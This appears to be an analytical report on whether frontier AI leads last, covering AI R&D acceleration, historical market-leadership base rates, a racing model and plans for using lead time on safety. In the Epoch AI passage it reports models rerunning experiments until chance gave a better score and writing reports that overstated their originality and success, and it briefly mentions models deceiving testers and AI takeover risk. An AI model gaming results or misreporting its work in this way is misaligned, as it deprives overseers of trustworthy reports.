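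Doing more work doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same proportion. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If one kind of work can't replace the other, even instant coding would only double their output. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses similar reasoning to calculate how much more code a company could produce if its other work were a strict bottleneck. A larger increase in code would mean that the bottleneck was less strict or that much of the new code was wasted.

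Asking researchers how much faster they have become doesn't help much either. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did before October 2025, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI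 and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. But a speed-up at Anthropic is little evidence that its lead will last unless other developers are speeding up less.

METR's data contain a hint that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, compared with only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. If the old rate was 14 points a year, a leader improving at 1.9 times that rate would gain 7 points a year on a rival improving at 1.4 times, which is more than four months of the rival's progress. But Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned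 to benchmarks than other companies' models, according to METR's explanations in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also hasn't pulled away among released models, since its best is tied with OpenAI's on the ECI.

### What AI still can't do

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a new research method without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for AI, to find a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their methods with one that people had recently invented and neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

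Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier work. After correcting for the extra time and excluding gains from outside the task's scope, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that overstated how original and successful their work was. A company that used such models for research would need people to check everything, which would cancel some of the gain in speed.

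Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper on the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This is a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

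Other tests also show weak judgment. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents perform unevenly even on well-defined tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

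AI is therefore making researchers considerably faster without replacing them. The leading developers still depend on people to choose what to work on, and those people can change employers.

### Would chips and leaks keep rivals close?

If automated researchers produce plenty of ideas, the number of experiments a company's chips can run may limit its progress. AI agents also need chips to run, and according to Udinmwen, some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. OpenAI had modestly more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a shortage of chips should keep their research speeds fairly close.

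This protection is limited because a developer whose AI chooses better experiments can learn more from the same chips, and one with more revenue can buy more of them. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic in the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

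Anthropic said the redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently thinks its rivals could use what it knows, and the method behind reasoning models did spread within months.

If AI speeds up research, methods must also leak faster for rivals to stay as close as they are now. When research moves twice as fast, a rival that takes four months to copy a method falls as far behind in capability as it would have in eight months at the old pace. Leaks may also become rarer if AI does more of the work, because fewer employees may know enough about a method to take it to another company.

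Developers also share their lead when they sell their best models. In a small trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in the full eight. So a better model can give researchers an advantage, at least on this task. But Fable 5 was on public sale, so Anthropic's researchers didn't have that advantage to themselves, as they would with an unreleased model.

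### Signs that a lead is widening

A lead is better measured in months than in points. When progress speeds up, the gap in points can grow even though the follower is no more months behind than before. The table lists signs that outsiders could track.

| What to measure | Lead widening | Lead closing | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a rival matches the leader's ECI score | Longer with each generation | Shorter with each generation | OpenAI and Anthropic tied in November 2026 |
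| Each developer's rate of progress | Leader is faster for a year or more | Rivals are as fast or faster | 1.9 times the old rate at Anthropic, 1.4 times across all developers, for disputed reasons |
| Time until rivals reproduce a new method | Longer | Shorter | Four months for reasoning models |
| Leader's share of computing power | Growing | Shrinking | OpenAI narrowly ahead at the end of 2025 |
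| Gap between a developer's best unreleased and released models | Growing only at the leader | Similar at all developers | Unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no common measure |

No single sign is enough to show that AI research done by AI is making a lead permanent. A developer's released models can fall behind its rivals' because it is holding back a better one, and Google didn't gain the lead despite having a large share of the world's chips. The strongest evidence would be a developer progressing faster than its rivals for several model generations without a matching advantage in chips.

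It would also help to know which parts of research AI has taken over. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Higher ratings for choosing research directions would be more informative than further gains in coding, because coding is already highly automated at every leading developer. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, tracks the company's use of agents, its number of experiments and its own version of the ECI. Comparable figures from its competitors would show whether one company's research was speeding up more than the others'.

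Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test. If one developer's model passed it many months before any other developer's, that developer would have a research tool its rivals lacked, as long as it kept the model private.

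## How long should today's leaders be expected to last?

Unless automated research makes a lead permanent, a forecast can start from a base rate, how often leaders in similar positions have kept their place. It is hard to decide which positions are similar, and depending on the choice, the estimated chance that a leader will still be first in five years ranges from almost zero to 98%.

### From a rate to a forecast

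The simplest method assumes a constant hazard rate, so that a leader is as likely to fall this week as in any other, however long it has led. Half of all leads then survive one median lead, a quarter survive two, and so on:

chance of still leading = 0.5^(time / median lead)

Since GPT-4's long lead ended, the median model lead has been seven weeks. A year contains about 7.4 such periods, so about 0.6% of leading models (0.5^7.4) would still be first a year later. For companies, whose median lead is 84 days, the same formula gives 5%.

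If we use a constant yearly risk of displacement instead of a median, a leader's chance of lasting n years is (1 − risk)^n. A firm with a 5% yearly risk has a 77% chance of leading for five years in a row, and a firm with a 10% risk has a 59% chance. These two rates are only illustrations, but they are typical of ordinary industries.

In practice, the risk that a leader will be overtaken is rarely constant. If it were constant and the median lead lasted seven weeks, a given lead would have a 0.7% chance of lasting as long as GPT-4's, yet GPT-4's was the first lead in the record. The risk was probably lower in 2023, when OpenAI had fewer close rivals and the field was moving more slowly.

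### Pioneers and early leaders

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders. Earlier research had found that about half of all pioneers still led their markets, but much of it relied on company surveys. Failed companies couldn't answer them, and successful ones tended to remember themselves as the first. In one widely used database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used 450 articles and 125 books, looking for sources written close to the events.

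Golder and Tellis could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 of the categories. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning their brand was no longer sold in the category, and four (11%) still led. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as pioneers of other goods, which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change.

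Early leaders, the companies with the largest market share when sales first took off, did much better. They had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and 53% still led while only 8% had failed. In the postwar categories, 44% of early leaders still led. Judging by the entry dates Golder and Tellis list, the early leaders in those categories had been in their markets for about 23 years on average, so they lost the lead at roughly 3.5% a year.

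OpenAI could count as either a pioneer or an early leader. It started selling access to a large language model in 2020, before most of its current rivals existed, and it had the most users and revenue when the market took off. Its chances of staying ahead would be poor if it follows the record of past pioneers, but fairly good if it follows that of early leaders. We can't yet tell when the early growth phase will end, and if AI sales keep multiplying for another decade, historians may call Anthropic the early leader.

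### How much of a long lead is luck?

Chance alone can keep one of two equally good companies ahead of the other for a long time, so a company that leads for 20 years may not be exceptional. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, worked out how much persistence luck alone would produce. He used yearly market shares from 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999. Mergers between leading firms were very rare in these industries, so they hardly affected the results.

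The benchmark is a random walk, in which the gap between the top two firms is as likely to grow as to shrink each year, whatever happened before. Sutton simulated it by drawing at random from the changes that had occurred in each industry. He used the square roots of market shares because a large firm's share typically moves by more percentage points in a year than a small firm's.

The table shows how many of the 45 leaders had fallen behind the second-ranked firm at least once, counting from the fifth year of the data.

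| Years later | Actually overtaken | Expected from luck | 95% range for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

Three-quarters of the leaders had stayed ahead of that rival for 15 years, but luck alone would have produced nearly as much stability. Sutton repeated the analysis from four starting years. For two of them, the rate of overtaking was below the range expected from luck alone, so real advantages probably played some part.

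The risk of being overtaken also fell over time, from about 4.4% a year in the first five years to 0.6% a year in the next ten, because the narrow leads had already been lost. A single average rate therefore overstates the risk for a leader that is far ahead and understates it for one that is barely ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on the ECI, so whichever pulls ahead next will start with a narrow lead.

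Sutton also looked at what happened after two firms drew level. In 18 industries this happened early enough to leave some years to study, and he split those years in half. Under a random walk, the chance of another overtaking in the second half is 50%, however volatile the industry, so it would be expected in nine of the 18 industries. Sutton found it in only five. A firm that had pulled ahead was often the stronger one and stayed ahead.

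The industries behaved very differently. Cash registers went from stand-alone machines to electronic ones and then to computer networks, and leadership changed with each advance. Margarine makers also constantly launched new varieties, but their market shares barely changed because competitors immediately copied anything that sold. In pocket calculators, the top two firms both spent heavily on innovation and gained share while the smaller firms shrank. Sutton concluded that no single mechanism makes leadership last or fail across industries.

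### Staying near the top

Staying in a leading group is easier than staying first. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured how often one of the four largest American firms in an industry, ranked by sales, dropped out of the top four within four years. This rate rose until about 2000, then fell. In a 2022 article for MIT Technology Review, *How technology is slowing innovation*, Bessen reports that it fell from more than 20% to about 10%. At those rates, a top-four firm's chance of still being in the top four after five years rose from about 76% to 88%.

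Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the change to software that large firms develop for their own use, such as Walmart's inventory systems. Such software costs a lot to develop but little to extend to another store or customer, so the largest firms gain most from it. Mergers fit the timing less well, because the top four firms' acquisitions peaked in the mid-1990s and then held steady at about 0.6 a year, according to Michel's summary of the research. Michel also reports that lobbying didn't explain the change. The strategy researcher Bennett found a similar turning point using a different measure of persistence at the top, which fell from the mid-1980s until about 2000 and then recovered.

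New industries often go through a shakeout, in which most producers disappear. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) studied four American examples: cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. The best known is the car industry, which had 272 manufacturers in 1909 and nine in 1941 (Klepper, 2001, *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*). At most about 3% of the 1909 manufacturers therefore lasted until 1941.

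The top two carmakers, Ford and General Motors, fared far better. Together they made 38% of American cars in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s, and both still dominated the industry decades later. But General Motors replaced Ford in first place around 1930.

Klepper's explanation is relevant to AI because in his model large firms win even though rivals can copy every improvement for free after one period. A discovery that saves $1 per car is worth $100,000 to a firm making 100,000 cars and $1,000 to a firm making 1,000. The large firm therefore has more reason to pay for research, gets the benefit first, and uses its lower costs to grow. Eventually prices fall so low that new firms can't enter profitably. Similarly, a developer with a billion users gains more than a small one from a cheaper way to run its models, even if the method leaks a few months later.

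A latecomer could still reach the top of the car industry, as Chrysler did. Walter Chrysler, a former president of General Motors' Buick division, created the company in 1924 by reorganizing two established car makers that had merged after running into trouble. The industry was almost 30 years old by then, and almost no new companies were entering it. By the 1930s Chrysler was one of the three companies that together made more than 80% of American cars. Experienced people and an existing company's factories were enough to enter the industry, even after it had become too late to start from nothing.

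If AI is heading for a shakeout, most of the 47 language model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026 will disappear, while the leaders' positions may become more secure. But Klepper and Simons chose industries that had already had sharp shakeouts, and nobody knows whether AI will have one.

### Why the comparison decides the answer

The next table converts these results to a common scale. The figures in the third column are rough because they assume a constant risk. The last row comes from a magazine survey that Golder and Tellis discuss. In that survey, 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, such as Kodak cameras and Singer sewing machines, still led in 1983.

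| Comparison | What had to last | Lost per year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models since GPT-4's lead | First place on the ECI | 99% | 0% |
| AI developers, 2023–2026 | First place on the ECI | 95% | 0% |
| Postwar pioneers | First place in sales | 13% | 50% |
| American firms at the end of the 1990s | Place in the top four | 5% | 76% |
| Japanese market leaders | Lead over the second firm | 4% | 80% |
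| Postwar early leaders | First place in sales | 3.5% | 84% |
| American firms more recently | Place in the top four | 3% | 88% |
| American brands, 1923–1983 | First place in sales | 0.5% | 98% |

Most of the difference between the top two rows and the others is due to what the studies measured. The ECI measures product quality, while the industry studies measure sales, which change more slowly because customers don't all switch as soon as a better product comes out. If Sutton had ranked Japanese cameras by technical quality each month, he would presumably have found far more changes at the top.

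Researchers' choice of cases also matters. The brands in the last row came from markets that had been unusually stable, so 98% is much too high for a new technology. Photolithography is a poor guide for the opposite reason, because its leader changed frequently.

AI's own record is the best guide to who will have the best model next year, because it tracks model quality directly and includes many changes of leader. It is a weak guide to the next five years, because it covers less than four years and includes no change as large as a move to a new kind of AI system. The studies of sales are more useful for predicting who will stay in the leading group over the long term, because that depends on customers and money as well as on having a good model.

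### Winning the lead back

The calculations so far treat the loss of a lead as permanent. That makes sense for typesetting machines, but OpenAI lost first place on the ECI five times between February 2024 and June 2026 and regained it within three months each time.

A company can be far more likely to lead a year from now than to lead continuously until then, because it can lose the lead and regain it. In Epoch AI's September scores, on 66% of the days from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until 9 June 2025, the leading company was also in the lead exactly a year later. Yet no company led for a whole year without a break.

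OpenAI was the leader in all of those matches. On days when OpenAI led, it was also first a year later 79% of the time. On the 140 days when Anthropic or Google DeepMind led, the leader was never first a year later. The 66% therefore reflects OpenAI's record of returning to the lead, and it would be a mistake to apply it to whichever company is in front. Anthropic took 21 months to regain the lead it lost in September 2024, and Google DeepMind took seven months to regain the one it lost in April 2025.

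In Sutton's random walk, once one of two equally strong companies catches up with the other, each is equally likely to be ahead at any later date. The chance that today's leader will be behind on a given date is therefore half the chance that its rival will have caught up by then. If the rival is 80% likely to catch up within a year, the leader still has a 60% chance of being ahead at the end of that year. If the two companies start level, each has a 50% chance of leading, minus half the chance that some other company leads.

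### Published forecasts

In early 2026, *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, predicted which developer would be first at the end of the year. It ranked five developers on five measures.

| Developer | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automated research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
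| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average across the measures, but the forecast's author predicted that Anthropic would lead, because they thought talent and automated research mattered most. Anthropic moves ahead of Google if each of those two measures counts more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others. The author thought Google and OpenAI might tie for second.

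The forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic has the top model on Artificial Analysis' index and shares first place on the ECI, although OpenAI is ahead on GDPx. Google, which the simple average put first, is behind both Anthropic and OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index. FutureSearch was too pessimistic about Meta and xAI, which Artificial Analysis ranked third and fourth among developers in September.

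It's hard to say how much skill this forecast took. FutureSearch set no rule for deciding who was first, beyond the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed". It also believed Anthropic probably had the best model already, so it was predicting that the leader would stay ahead. On the ECI, however, OpenAI was five points ahead of Anthropic at the time. The forecast's more interesting claim, which has proved right, was that Anthropic could win despite ranking last in both data and computing power.

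State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* has a clearer test. It predicts that a Chinese developer will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as LM Arena or Artificial Analysis' index. First place in a single subject isn't enough, and the lead has to survive routine updates of the ranking. The result must also be strong enough to change how AI users see the field, which is much harder to judge.

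At its last update, the page listed Chinese models in the top five on LM Arena, though none had taken and held first place. State of AI described the remaining gap as about one release cycle. That seems optimistic judging by the ECI, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four and a half months behind at release. American developers usually release something better while Chinese developers are catching up, so closing a one-cycle gap takes more than one release.

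In 2025, the betting site Polymarket ran monthly markets on which company had the best AI model and settled them by the top score on LM Arena. The prices were therefore forecasts of a popularity vote on a set date. A company can win that vote while another leads on the ECI, so the odds aren't direct forecasts of capability.

### Estimates for 2027 and 2031

The ranges below are this report's own estimates. A company counts as first in a given year if its best released model has the highest ECI score that December, and as part of the leading group if it is among the top seven developers on the same index. A developer that changes owners but keeps releasing its own models counts as the same developer, as xAI does under SpaceX.

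| What would have to be true | December 2027 | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is still the top model | 0.5–3% | Under 0.1% |
| The next company to break the tie has led without interruption | 3–15% | 1–5% |
| Anthropic is first (the same range applies to OpenAI) | 35–50% | 15–35% |
| OpenAI is in the leading group (the same range applies to Anthropic and Google) | 90–97% | 60–85% |
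| Moonshot is in the leading group (the same range applies to Alibaba, SpaceX and DeepSeek) | 70–90% | 25–50% |

**The top model.** A seven-week median lead implies a 0.6% chance that today's top model will still lead after a year. The upper end of the estimate is higher because GPT-4 led for almost a year, and because a long pause in releases, voluntary or government-ordered, could keep an old model in front. Even such a pause would hardly raise the chance that the model still leads after five years.

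**An unbroken lead.** The median developer lead implies about a 5% chance that a lead will last one year without a break. OpenAI's own leads were longer, averaging 204 days, which implies about 17%. The top of the one-year range is a little lower than that because the field is more crowded than it was in 2023. Over five years, both rates imply a chance of practically zero. The five-year range of 1–5% almost entirely reflects the chance that automated research will make a lead permanent, and readers who consider that likely have reason to choose a higher number.

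Anthropic and OpenAI start level, so under a random walk each would have a 50% chance of being the top developer if no other company could win. One of the two led on 97% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026. But Google has come closer with Gemini 4, and Meta and SpaceX have also been catching up. The middle of the range leaves about 15% for all other companies, and Google should get most of that. OpenAI has a better record of regaining the lead, while Anthropic has higher revenue and apparently faster progress. Neither case is strong enough to justify separate ranges.

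The middle of the range implies an even chance that either Anthropic or OpenAI will be first in 2031. That is well below the 59% to 77% chance that a single leader would keep its position for five years if its yearly risk of losing it were 5% to 10%. The estimate is lower partly because those rates suit companies with a clear lead in sales, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a clear lead in capability. Five years is also long enough for a technological transition bigger than reasoning models.

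**The leading group.** Between August 2024 and August 2026, companies in the top seven kept their places from one year to the next in 12 of 14 cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so in all six of their cases, and the other companies in six of eight. Six successes don't prove that the risk is zero. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives an 88% chance of keeping a place each year. The top-four firms in the American data kept theirs about 97% of the time in recent years. The annual range of 90% to 97% lies mostly between these figures and compounds to 59% to 86% over five years.

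For the other four companies, if six out of eight leaders (75%) keep their place each year, the chance of staying a leader for five years in a row is 24%. Most of the estimated range for 2031 is above 24% because a company that drops out can return, as Meta very nearly did in August 2026. American chip controls lower the estimate for the three Chinese companies. SpaceX would be in the upper half of the range because it has better access to chips and capital.

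The group's history supports a wide range of forecasts for 2031. Four of the seven companies in the August 2026 group (Anthropic, Moonshot, xAI and DeepSeek) did not exist at the start of 2021, so a list made then could have included at most three of the seven. Entering has become more expensive since then, but a new company could still do it as Chrysler did, with experienced people and the remains of an older firm.

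If each of the three strongest companies has a 73% chance of still being in the leading group in 2031, and their fortunes are independent, the chance that all three remain is only 39%. But their fortunes are linked, because a collapse in AI investment would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. Google would be the most likely to survive such a collapse because it has profits from other businesses.

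## Why would a change of leader make AI more or less safe?

Safety work takes time, because a developer may have to retrain a model that has learned to deceive its testers, or hold back a release until outside experts have examined it. A developer with a year's lead over its nearest competitor would still be in front after a three-month delay, but one with a two-week lead would lose first place, and perhaps customers and investors too.

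A developer can therefore use its lead time to work on safety. A new leader may have more or less lead time than the old one, and may be more or less willing to use it for safety. When one company overtakes another, it has hardly any lead time at first because the two are almost level.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this argument into mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down:

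score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices.

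Suppose Alder has a capability of 1.4 and Birch 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.8. Birch could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success, worth 0.3. If it lets Alder win, there is a 60% chance of a success that Birch values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. Birch gains nothing by cutting corners, so Alder can keep its safety at 0.6. At 0.7, Birch would do better by undercutting it. In general,

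leader's safety = lead over the second team / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Here Alder's lead is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 40%. With half the lead, the risk would be 70%.

The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the average risk of disaster when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
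|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the best two are usually closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Knowing where rivals stand also adds to the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is right behind will cut its precautions, while one that doesn't know where anyone stands has less reason to.

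Neither result holds in every case. If skill matters much more than cutting corners (µ = 6, with enmity at 0.5) and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

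Frontier AI most closely matches the bottom row of the table, because every developer can test its rivals' released models. The number of developers close to the leader has also more than doubled since 2024. In this model, both facts imply more risk.

However, the model gives all the teams the same preferences, so a change of leader affects safety only through the size of the gap, not because the new leader is more careful or more reckless. It also assumes that there is a single finishing line and that precautions always slow a team down. In reality, some safety work improves the product. Training on human feedback, which taught ChatGPT to follow instructions, began partly as safety research. The model also excludes the possibility that a developer in second or third place could cause a disaster. If that is a serious danger, a leader that slows down doesn't remove the risk.

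### Evidence from airlines

Airline accidents are on record, so we can use them to check whether companies under pressure become less careful. The economist Nancy Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profit margins went on to have more accidents and incidents, meaning dangerous events short of an accident. The link was strongest among the smaller carriers. An earlier study by Devra Golbe (1986) had found no clear link between profits and safety, so the effect isn't easy to detect even in an industry with decades of data.

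Rose measured financial pressure, not competition from a close rival. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, competition increased but the accident rate kept falling. A financially weak airline may also be badly managed, which would hurt both its profits and its safety.

Still, the effect may be larger in AI for two reasons. An unprofitable airline must meet government maintenance and training standards, while AI developers set many of their own. An airline also loses passengers after a crash, but much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who aren't its developer's customers. If safety depends on a developer's finances, OpenAI's heavy losses are a bigger concern than the times it has fallen out of first place.

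Direct evidence from AI is mostly anecdotal. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, under pressure to release models quickly, had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, and both accounts could be true.

### Plans for spending a lead

Some researchers have worked out what a developer should do with its lead time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario where the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists it alongside the group's four alternatives, which differ in where the time for safety work comes from.

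| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| S | Governments shut development down | As long as the ban holds |
| A | The United States and China slow down and inspect each other's data centers | About ten years |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leading developer spends its lead | 1 to 12 months |
| D | Developers race | Little or none |

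Under Plan A, a treaty provides the time, so it matters less which company is ahead. Plan C depends completely on which company is ahead. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes the technical advice for Plan C, the plan requires a leader that takes the danger seriously enough to stop for several months, and competitors that will overtake it within a year.

The leader first keeps going until its AI can take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops making its models more capable and puts them to work on safety. It waits until then because better models get more safety work done in each month of the pause. The company uses most of its lead this way but keeps some in reserve, because the AI systems will also need time to proceed carefully once the company lets them manage the development of their successors. A company with a very large lead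 could pause earlier, at less risk.

Even this plan is poor, according to its designers. They say its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, because a few months may be too short. They also expect real companies to do something less sensible.

In December 2026 no company could carry out Plan C alone. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on the ECI, so either would lose its place by pausing for even a month, unless it has a much stronger model in reserve. Together they lead the Chinese developers by roughly five to seven months. A joint pause might shrink that lead by less than the length of the pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. But Chinese developers can still use methods that have already leaked to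 catch up, so a pause would shrink the lead even if they then found it hard to go further.

Faster American development could also reduce racing, because a bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause, as the research group Forethought points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work as well as people can.) But Forethought also notes that a government that built up its lead to beat China may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

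### Should careful developers stay at the frontier?

Plan C depends on a careful company being in the lead, and Anthropic justifies its own existence in much the same way. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful companies at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it also argued that some dangers can only be studied in the most capable models, and that it needs those models to do useful safety research.

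A leading company can also influence its competitors. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. Governments were pressing for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example can't be the only reason they did so.

Anthropic's plans are more guarded in its stock market filing, which warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI.

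That position is rational for a company tied for first place, and the racing model predicts it. But it weakens the argument that a careful leader would use its lead to make time for safety, because Anthropic has no lead to use and doesn't plan to fall behind on purpose. The remaining case for a careful leader is the value of its research and influence. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, which is plausible for a document meant to sell shares.

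Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects the whole argument. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter to researchers at frontier developers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He grants that staying gives them access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main aim of getting the next model ready to ship.

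Bengio describes two justifications for racing: the United States must automate AI research before China does, and each American company believes only it would use the result morally. He accepts neither, because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. He is also recruiting for an alternative, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

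Some invented numbers show where Anthropic and Bengio disagree. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if an ordinary developer wins and 10% if a careful one does. Suppose also that the careful developer's participation tightens the race and adds 3 percentage points to both figures. Participating then lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer has more than a 30% chance of winning. If careful development lowered the risk only from 20% to 18%, participating would raise the overall risk from 20% to 21% even if the careful developer was certain to win.

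Anthropic's position holds only if developers differ greatly in safety and Anthropic has little effect on the race. Bengio's letter implies that the difference is small and the effect is large. Nobody has measured either, but Anthropic has clearly made the race closer, since it has repeatedly taken first place from OpenAI.

The same reasoning applies to a single employee. Someone who leaves may do safer work elsewhere, but the company will probably hire a replacement who worries less about the risks. Bengio's advice is strongest for people whose work mainly helps to ship the next model, and weakest for the few who could delay a dangerous release.

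A whole company could also follow a version of his advice. The Plan C roadmap includes an option called "self immolation", in which the leader stops improving its models, lets others overtake it and gives them the results of its safety research. This would show governments that the company means its warnings. However, competitors might not use the research, and the roadmap expresses doubt that any chief executive would agree.

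### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI once made a similar promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. The Charter warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within the next two years (Charter text archived by ETO; Euronews, *OpenAI just changed its principals*, 2026).

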